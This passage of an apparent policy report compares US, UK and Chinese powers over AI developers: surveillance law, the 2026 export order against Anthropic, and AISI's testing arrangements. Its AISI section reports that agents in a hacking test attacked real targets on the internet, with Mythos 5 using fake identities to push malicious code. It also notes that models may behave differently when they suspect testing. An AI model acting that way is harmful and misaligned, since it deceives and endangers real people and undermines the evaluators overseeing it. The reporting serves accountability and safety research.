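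The request may also have been less unusual than it looked. When interstice (2026) reposted VandeHei's article on the forum LessWrong, the poster highlighted its claim that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. The article likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If the claim is accurate, developers have been treating the NSA's opinion as almost a veto, even though the June order promised no licensing. However, the claim rests on private conversations, and the June order provides no public record that could be used to check it.

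The episode also weakens the American complaint that China's two-day reporting rule lets its intelligence agencies read about software flaws before anyone fixes them. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, learned of weaknesses in widely used encryption long before foreign users did. It counts in Washington's favour that the American companies chose to report the weaknesses and that the NSA then warned the public. But a foreign government cannot know whether the agency used the findings before it warned the public.

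### State laws and bills in Congress

The law requires companies to disclose some information, whether or not they want to. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models above the same computing threshold as Biden's order. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. The largest fine is $1 million per violation.

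SB 53 requires companies to assess in-house use of their models, which CAISI's agreements may not cover. The company writes the resulting summary itself, and the law gives officials no right to test the model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while empowering public bodies to verify their claims. It argues that California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state may pass incident reports on to federal officials but does not have to.

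California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's usual one, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These laws set minimum requirements for companies that operate in those states.

Several members of Congress want federal law to require AI firms to give the government access. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026, the same week that OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Trahan then co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. She objects to leaving oversight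 "buried inside the national security apparatus". The SAFE AI and MONITOR bills would also make access compulsory.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Trump opposes federal legislation. In September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress rather than the states must act, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. That argument applies to talks with China, because a federal reporting law would send news of an accident to the government that has to answer for it abroad.

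### How consent looks from Beijing

A month before the September accord, a Chinese state-linked social media account demanded proof that common rules bind American AI companies. The accord only partly meets that demand. It includes audits, but signatories can ignore them without a legal penalty. Chinese officials also cannot learn from the federal framework what Anthropic has agreed to show the NSA, although they can read in California's law what the company must report.

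Asia Society's analysts noted that other Chinese observers have the opposite worry, that American developers are becoming part of the national-security state. Those observers have had more evidence since June. The head of the NSA decides which models need special review, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that oversees the accord.

Both worries have some basis, and American officials will struggle to answer them together. If they stress that companies are free to refuse, they admit that they cannot promise how the companies will behave. Stressing how closely the companies cooperate would support the suspicion that this freedom is only nominal. A Chinese reader could cite the cryptography request as evidence for either worry.

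Chinese specialists also have little chance to check for themselves. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models and publish an evaluation because anyone can download the weights. The leading American models, which worry Beijing most, are closed, so Chinese researchers lack the direct access they consider necessary for a serious assessment.

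## American surveillance orders and the 2026 export order against Anthropic

American AI developers can decline a CAISI test but not a federal surveillance or export order. Surveillance law lets intelligence agencies demand customers' data in secret, and export law lets the Commerce Department cut off a product's foreign users. Commerce used this power against Anthropic on 12 June 2026. By coincidence, Section 702, the best-known surveillance provision, expired the same day.

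### Demands for customers' data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from companies in the United States, without a separate court order for each person. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence start the process with a certification and write rules for choosing targets, protecting information about Americans and searching what the agencies collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which works mostly in secret, can approve the rules for up to a year. Officials then send directives to communications companies, which must help immediately and keep the collection secret.

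The judges review the rules but not the individual targets, whom the agencies select by phone number or email address. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. A company can challenge a directive before the FISC. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that if a company refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to compel it, and the court can hold it in contempt. Yahoo fought an order under a forerunner of Section 702 in 2008 and lost. The government kept Yahoo's name secret for five years, and the company later said that officials had threatened to fine it $250,000 a day.

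A federal agency, usually the FBI, can issue a national security letter without asking a judge first, and can forbid the recipient to disclose it, according to *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024). The agency can use letters to internet companies to get limited information about a user's identity, but not the content of messages. A company that objects to the gag can require the government to justify it in court.

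In ordinary criminal investigations, the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad, which settled a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. Investigators still generally need a judge's warrant to read the content. The Act lets a company ask the court to cancel a demand that would make it break a foreign country's law, but only if that country has an agreement with Washington, and China has none.

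All these powers target a company's customers. The government could use a directive to obtain a foreign user's conversations with a chatbot, and a national security letter to help identify the user. Neither is a way to find out whether an unreleased model escaped its controls or how well it did in a hacking test.

### Whether AI developers are covered

Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to obey a Section 702 directive. The original definition covered telephone companies, services that let users send messages, and computer storage or processing services offered to the public. Peter Swire, an American privacy scholar, wrote in an analysis on the website of the law firm Alston & Bird that this definition was already broad, mainly because of the messaging category.

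In a 2022 case, however, a provider asked the FISC (2023) to set aside a directive. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the judges went through the company's services one by one and found that it did not meet the definition. The government made the case public in redacted form a year later, but the company's name is still secret.

Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the law to cover any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or that might do so. It exempted places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the change exposed "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations to surveillance demands. The Justice Department promised in 2024 to use the new wording only for the kind of provider involved in the court case. But the government has not said publicly what kind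 that was, so outsiders cannot check whether it has kept the promise.

AI developers were probably covered even before the 2024 change. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that chatbot companies are providers under the Stored Communications Act, which governs police access to stored messages. Courts have long treated a search query as a communication, and a chatbot prompt is much the same. A Homeland Security agent relied on the Act to seek a warrant for an OpenAI user's data, although Pfefferkorn concedes the agent may have copied standard wording without much thought. FISA's definitions of messaging and storage services come from the same body of law, so the argument should carry over to Section 702. The 2024 wording makes it even harder for a developer with its own data centres to claim it is not a provider.

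The developers' reports do not rule out such demands. Anthropic says it received between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives in 2024, targeting between 0 and 99 accounts. The range includes zero, so a reader cannot tell whether it received any. Anthropic publishes these figures after a one-year delay. OpenAI leaves national security requests out of its main table because the government requires companies to report them separately.

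### A law that expired and still applies

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress postponed the expiry to June but could not agree on a renewal. The surveillance continued because the FISC had reportedly approved a one-year certification in March, and the law keeps existing directives in force until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the last day it can continue on this basis. Companies that ignore a directive still risk large fines, as EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, points out.

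In November the Trump administration asked Congress to restore the law, and senior Democrats on the intelligence committees also wanted to renew it before the new Congress took office. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewing it without major reforms. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not settled this by 18 November.

Critics of Section 702 most want a rule requiring agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. The FBI made 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. A warrant rule could matter a great deal to Americans, but it would do nothing for a Chinese engineer who uses an American email service. If Congress let Section 702 lapse for good, agencies would need an individual order for each target and would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign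 power or its agent. That would probably be easy to show for a Chinese official and harder for a student or a businessman, so the lapse would protect the Chinese state less than it protected ordinary Chinese people.

### PRISM and the companies' denials

In June 2013 The Guardian and The Washington Post published slides that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The slides described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from nine American internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. One slide referred to collection "directly from the servers" of the companies.

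The heads of Google and Facebook replied that they had never heard of PRISM and had not given any government direct access to their servers. A year later the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, explained that the programme worked through Section 702 directives. The government sent a company a target's email address or similar identifier, and the company had to hand over the messages to and from that identifier. The denials may well have been accurate about the servers, but they left out the orders, which the companies could not lawfully discuss.

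The companies then pressed for permission to publish more. A week after the leak, Facebook (2013) released a total that included national security requests, which it said no company had previously been allowed to do. The total for the second half of 2012 was between 9,000 and 10,000, but it also included requests from local police, for example about missing children, so readers could not tell how many concerned intelligence. In a 2014 compromise, the government let companies report FISA requests and national security letters separately, in ranges (Facebook 2014), which is why Anthropic reports 0 to 99.

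Chinese officials and state media used the leak against American suppliers as a group. In June 2013 China Economic Weekly, a magazine from the People's Daily group, warned of eight American "guardian warriors" inside China's networks: Cisco, IBM, Google, Qualcomm, Intel, Apple, Oracle and Microsoft. Of these, only Google, Apple and Microsoft were on the PRISM slides. In May 2014 Beijing announced security reviews for important technology products, and its central procurement office barred Windows 8 from new government computers. Reuters reported in February 2015 that the central government's approved purchasing list had included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014. Chinese suppliers had gained most of the new places on the list.

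Commercial motives also played a part. Some people in the industry told Reuters that China was mainly protecting its own companies, and Alibaba had begun replacing IBM and Oracle products to save money well before Snowden's leaks. But there was also evidence to support the security fears. Another leaked document showed NSA staff opening Cisco equipment in transit to install surveillance tools, apparently without Cisco's help. A Chinese ministry that stopped buying from Cisco because it could not rule out American interference reasoned much as Australia later did about Huawei.

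America's allies also objected to the law. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, partly because it found that Section 702 gave Europeans too little protection.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a limited group. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had told Anthropic the release would be the first test case for the executive order of 2 June.

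Officials then learned of a reported way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to a Politico story cited in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the safeguards and did not commit to withdrawing the model.

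The two sides disagree about the tone of these talks. A senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to the company replied that officials gave no details in the first call and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The same source said Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Both sources are anonymous and have a stake in the dispute, but both describe an informal request that turned into an order within hours.

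At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic published its objections the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It promised to comply but complained that the letter gave no specifics about the national security concern. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

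### The likely legal basis

The government published neither the letter nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used these notices, known as "is-informed" letters, fairly often to stop American companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

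The letter to Anthropic was much broader than an ordinary is-informed letter, which concerns particular buyers. It covered nearly everyone who is not American. It applied to a product that had no earlier export restrictions and that customers were already using, so the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* likens the effect to a product recall. The letter also reached foreigners living in the United States, because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if nothing leaves the country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

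Alan Rozenshtein, an American legal scholar, told Understanding AI that the order was "facially plausible" in law and that export controls could create a licensing system in practice. Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order. It could have argued that a model for writing and checking software has little to do with weapons of mass destruction, but the 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the general law under which companies sue federal agencies. The company would probably have had to show that Commerce had violated the Constitution or clearly gone beyond the Act. Wilfully violating export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison.

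On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations, and Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the talks. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026), Fable 5 returned the next day but would now hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8.

By Anthropic's account, the order required only that it suspend access to a product, so officials gained no right to read test records or examine the model's weights. Anthropic had already let them see a good deal, since it says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the American government and Britain's AISI. But the suspension gave officials something to bargain with. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards for assessing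 models' security. A power to stop a product can therefore lead to more access, though the company calls the result cooperation and no statute defines its limits.

Other developers could see what might happen if they refused the government. That summer OpenAI restricted access to its latest models at the government's request, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*. OpenAI may have agreed with the government's reasons, but any developer would find it hard to treat such a request as purely voluntary after Anthropic had lost two products for more than two weeks.

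### What refusing the Pentagon cost

Anthropic had already faced consequences that year for refusing to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and in February gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

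The government could have ended the contracts and bought from someone else, but it went further. Besides declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, as the law firm Venable recounts in *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

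The Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one of them was unconstitutional retaliation, and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic even while treating it as a saboteur, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted that the restrictions built into Claude left the military unsure whether it would work when needed. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

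On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several rulings of this kind since 2018. For now, an American developer may refuse the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon may lawfully shut it out of military supply chains for doing so.

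### How Chinese law compares

The gap between the two countries is wide for some orders and narrow for others.

| Order | What officials can obtain or stop | Review | What the company can tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 directive | Communications of foreign targets | FISC approves the rules and hears challenges | Number of orders, in a broad range |
| National security letter | Limited records about a customer | No judge beforehand; courts can review the letter and its gag | Number of letters, in a broad range, while the gag lasts |
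| June 2026 export letter | Foreign nationals' access to two models | Limited, because the export law excludes most ordinary lawsuits | Anthropic described its terms the same day |
| Request under China's intelligence law | Support, assistance and cooperation | Complaint to the authorities; no court procedure in the law | Nothing it knows of the intelligence work |

A Chinese company that receives an intelligence request must keep it secret under Article 7 of the 2017 law, and an American company that receives a Section 702 directive has much the same duty. Neither can tell a foreign customer what it has handed over. Unlike the Chinese company, the American one can go to court, and the 2022 case shows that a company can win there. But Congress then widened the definition, which made that victory harder to repeat and less reassuring to foreigners.

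The closest match to the June order is China's Export Control Law of 2020, which also lets officials notify a company that an unlisted product needs a licence because of a risk to national security, and also covers transfers to foreigners inside the country. A company refused a licence can request an administrative review, but the outcome is final. Anthropic would have had only a few more routes to a court.

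The United States and China differ most clearly in what happens to a company that objects openly. Anthropic criticised the Commerce Department within hours of the letter and still got its models back. It sued the Pentagon with support from former judges, retired officers and employees of its competitors, and won one of its two cases. Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group's listing days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. Both governments have punished a prominent company for defying them, but an American judge could call the government's actions retaliation in a published ruling, and Anthropic could keep arguing its case in public while it waited.

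A published ruling does not always change what officials do. After the August decision, Pentagon official Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. He had some legal basis, because the second designation was still in force.

### Reactions in China

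Chinese officials have repeatedly cited PRISM in response to American complaints about Huawei and China's intelligence law. In 2013 a Defence Ministry spokesman called the affair proof of American hypocrisy about internet security. In 2020 Beijing turned the grievance into a diplomatic proposal, the Global Data Security Initiative, which asks states not to obtain data in other countries through companies without those countries' permission. Section 702 and the CLOUD Act allow roughly the practice that the initiative asks states to give up, though China's own intelligence law would also be hard to reconcile with it.

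The Chinese government has also made weaker claims about Section 702. In July 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center alleged that American agencies had invented Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Washington links to the Chinese state, partly to frighten Congress into renewing the law. Private companies and security agencies in several countries have published technical evidence that the group exists, so the allegation is hard to believe. The allegation does suggest that Chinese officials follow the American debate about Section 702 closely and see it as useful.

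The Anthropic disputes are newer, and the Chinese response to them has been more restrained. In April 2026 the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) ran a straightforward news report on the Pentagon case. CGTN attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to let Claude be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons. It also reported the California judge's first ruling for the company, so its audience could learn both that Washington had punished a developer and that a court had intervened.

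The June export order changed little for users in China, because Anthropic had already barred them. It had a greater effect on Chinese researchers in the United States, whom it shut out along with every other foreign national. The American AI critic Gary Marcus warned that such restrictions could push some Chinese researchers to return to China, according to the Miami Herald.

Chinese analysts who suspect that American developers are becoming part of the national-security state could find support in both disputes. The week before the order, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was already using Mythos for cyber attacks. Commerce then barred foreigners from the newer versions on security grounds, without publishing its reasons. These analysts could reasonably suspect that the US government wanted to keep a weapon to itself, although the order also shut out American companies that were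 using the models to repair their software.

The June order could also have helped Washington answer China's demand for proof that common rules bind American AI companies. American officials could cite it as evidence that they can stop a leading developer within hours. But they could not show Beijing a rule that had required the action, because the Commerce Department had acted through an unpublished letter to one company.

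## Britain's AI testing agreements and its secret notices to companies

Britain tests AI models with the companies' consent, much as it once inspected Huawei's products. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal right to see a model. But the government can give communications companies secret orders, and it has been in dispute with Apple over one since early 2025.

### From Bletchley Park to the memoranda

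In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Leading developers agreed there to let governments test their models before release, and Britain set up the body that became AISI. China signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks but was not part of the testing agreement. In 2024 the American and British governments agreed to develop tests together. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes this agreement as following through on the summit's commitments.

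The companies had not agreed to any timetable or penalties, and most were slow to give access. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had come close to letting the institute test models before release. Access improved later that year, when AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch.

AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then signed broader memoranda with three developers. In the first, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic agreed to continue researching the capabilities and security risks of AI systems with AISI, but did not promise to let AISI test any particular model. OpenAI's memorandum of July 2025 is mainly about economic growth and public services. According to DBTA's *OpenAI and UK Government Partner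 to Accelerate AI Innovation*, it includes a non-binding commitment to explore expanding the company's existing partnership with AISI.

Google DeepMind offered more in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), agreeing to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange information on signs of accelerating AI progress. But the text does not define "priority" or specify whether AISI gets models before release or with their safeguards removed. The memorandum runs for 36 months but is "voluntary, not legally binding", so DSIT could not enforce it if Google stopped giving access early.

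The two sides also agreed that taking part would neither help nor hurt Google when it bids for government work. The rule makes sense for fair procurement, but it means British ministers have given up, at least on paper, the kind of pressure that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. The ministers also want things from Google, such as AI tools for government departments and a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum.

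AISI has a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind, which covers shared data and joint publications, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. In May 2026 Microsoft signed testing agreements with both AISI and CAISI. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the work includes testing the company's frontier models and assessing their safeguards.

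### What AISI has tested and published

AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, when it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report. Its researchers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried to break. AISI also led the cybersecurity part of a joint exercise in which institutes from several countries compared methods for testing AI agents.

AISI's most important disclosure was about an incident in its own laboratory. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, an AI agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

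In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents had therefore not escaped from a sealed environment. AISI admitted that it had no system designed to monitor the test in real time.

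AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and published its account on 4 August. According to Noqta, a technology site, OpenAI published a parallel disclosure. The episode shows that a government tester can find and report dangerous behaviour without relying on the developer's account. It is not an example of a developer hiding an accident, because the tests took place on AISI's machines and AISI was the first to know.

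AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and resumed most of its work around the end of September (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Its researchers then recreated the test in simulation to find out why the model had behaved as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, though less markedly.

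Anthropic did its own analysis. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two analyses differed on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they had realised they were being tested. A foreign government that heard only from the company would have learned less.

### Washington's hold on British access

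Almost all the developers that AISI tests are American or American-owned. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the party to its memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. As written, the June 2026 export order against Anthropic would have shut out AISI's British staff too. The US Commerce Department lifted the order less than four weeks before the tests that went wrong.

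AISI lost access again on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first, although similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came just after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

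The White House had a defensible reason for the policy. It wanted to secure American computer systems before partners received models that might find those systems' weaknesses. But a senior official also justified the policy to Politico by saying "Because they're American companies", a reason that would apply to any model, whether or not it was good at hacking. Washington had also promised closer cooperation a year earlier. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and Britain committed the two governments to advancing the partnership between CAISI and AISI and improving their understanding of the most advanced models, but it did not guarantee either institute access to the other country's models.

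The Trump administration reversed its request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October that Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). American developers may again give AISI early access, but each company decides whether to do so, and Washington could repeat its request.

### The AI law that Britain has not passed

The Labour government took office in July 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but had not passed them by early December 2026. In November a cross-party committee of MPs listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model, require reports of incidents or stop a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary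 cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling in October to agree on how far its rules should go. That month it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The clause would make the kind of access AISI now gets by agreement a legal requirement, but a company with no staff or servers in Britain might still ignore an inspector.

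On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. He argued that, with development concentrated in the United States and China, acting alone could restrict Britain's access to foreign technology (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He told the BBC that no one country could pass such a law (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

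A developer could respond to such a law by leaving Britain out of a launch. But Britain lost access to new models in September without having passed one, so avoiding legislation does not guarantee access. Reynolds's objection is also weaker against rules that several countries adopt together. The MPs are collecting evidence on an international AI safety convention, which Britain could promote when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

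### Technical capability notices

British law gives the government much stronger powers when it wants communications data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a communications company a technical capability notice, a secret order to keep the technical means to comply with surveillance warrants. A judicial commissioner, a senior judge who reviews such decisions, must approve the notice first. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, explains that a notice can require a company to change its service, for example by building a way into encrypted data. Officials still need a warrant to read anyone's messages.

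The Act also bars a company from revealing that it has received a notice, or what the notice requires, without the home secretary's permission. The government will neither confirm nor deny that a notice exists. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces freedom of information law, upheld this policy even for a reported notice to Apple that newspapers had been writing about for a year. Its decision, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), accepted that the Home Office could refuse to tell a member of the public whether it held any information about the reported notice.

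An AI developer could plausibly receive a notice too, because the Act covers services that store or manage people's communications, and a chatbot stores conversations. Officials could use the notice to ensure they can read a suspect's chats, but it would be an odd way to obtain a model's weights or safety test results.

### The Apple case

In January 2025, the Home Office gave Apple a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most of a customer's iCloud data so that only the customer can unlock it. If a customer does not use the setting, Apple holds the keys to much of their data and can hand that data over in response to a warrant. According to Computer Weekly, the notice required Apple to provide the same access to the data of customers who do use it.

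In February Apple withdrew the setting from Britain instead of building a way around it. The Record points out that the company could not lawfully have named a notice as its reason, but Apple repeated that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" to any product. The withdrawal gave the Home Office some of what it wanted, because British customers were left with weaker protection, but it did not change the protection of customers elsewhere.

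Apple also complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears cases about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep the existence of the case secret and argued that naming the parties would damage national security. After a private hearing in March, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2025) rejected the Home Office's request on 7 April and published the "bare details" of the case, which were that Apple was suing the home secretary over the power to issue these notices. The contents of the notice remained secret.

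The tribunal then planned a seven-day hearing for early 2026 on "assumed facts", according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Under this method, judges decide whether an order would be lawful if certain facts were true, so they can hear much of the argument in public without the government confirming anything.

American pressure changed the case before the hearing. By July 2025 British officials were saying that the demand would cross American "red lines", according to a timeline in Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*. JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US* reports that in August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to American users' data. Later that month a court filing stated that the notice covered iCloud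 customers worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had withdrawn the first notice and issued another aimed at British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's case because circumstances had changed. Figueiredo (2026) notes in *End of Apple's UK encryption dispute sheds little light* that the dispute ended without a ruling and left other companies with little guidance.

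In August 2026 Apple filed a second complaint, against what Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data* (2026) calls a fresh demand for access to British users' data. The campaign group Privacy International was still pursuing its own challenge. A year and a half after the first notice, no court had decided whether the Home Office's demands on Apple were lawful.

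### What a foreign government might conclude

Beijing would probably judge the first Apple notice by its own Global Data Security Initiative. A demand for iCloud data worldwide would conflict with the initiative's limits on taking data from other countries and its request that companies not build backdoors. Chinese officials could also point out that Britain had counted Beijing's power over Huawei against the company.

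Britain can reasonably point to safeguards that China's intelligence law does not provide. A judge must approve each notice, Apple was able to sue, and the tribunal overruled the home secretary on secrecy. But a foreign government mostly hears about the notices that companies resist. Apple's customers could see that a setting had disappeared, whereas a company that complied might change nothing that outsiders would notice. So a developer's denial that it had received a notice would do little to reassure Beijing.

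A careful analyst would still distinguish the notices from AISI's tests, because they come from different departments and AISI cannot issue a notice. Western governments often fail to make the same distinction between China's intelligence agencies and its chatbot regulator.

AISI's own access may worry a rival more. AISI has held versions of leading American models with the filters against hacking switched off. The NCSC, which helped AISI improve its security, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A Chinese official could suspect that what AISI learns also helps British hackers. AISI's report on its July accident is some evidence of good faith, because it embarrassed the institute and gave outsiders details they could check with GitHub, the site where the agents had acted.

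The events of September 2026 make it harder for Britain to become a trusted third party that tests American models and tells Beijing what it finds. Chinese officials now know that the White House can ask developers to keep a model from AISI, and that at least one developer has released a model without giving it to AISI first.

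## The US–China channel for reporting AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI accidents. Officials can only report accidents they know about, and in two of the year's best-known accidents, private companies were best placed to notice first.

### From Geneva to the Washington summit

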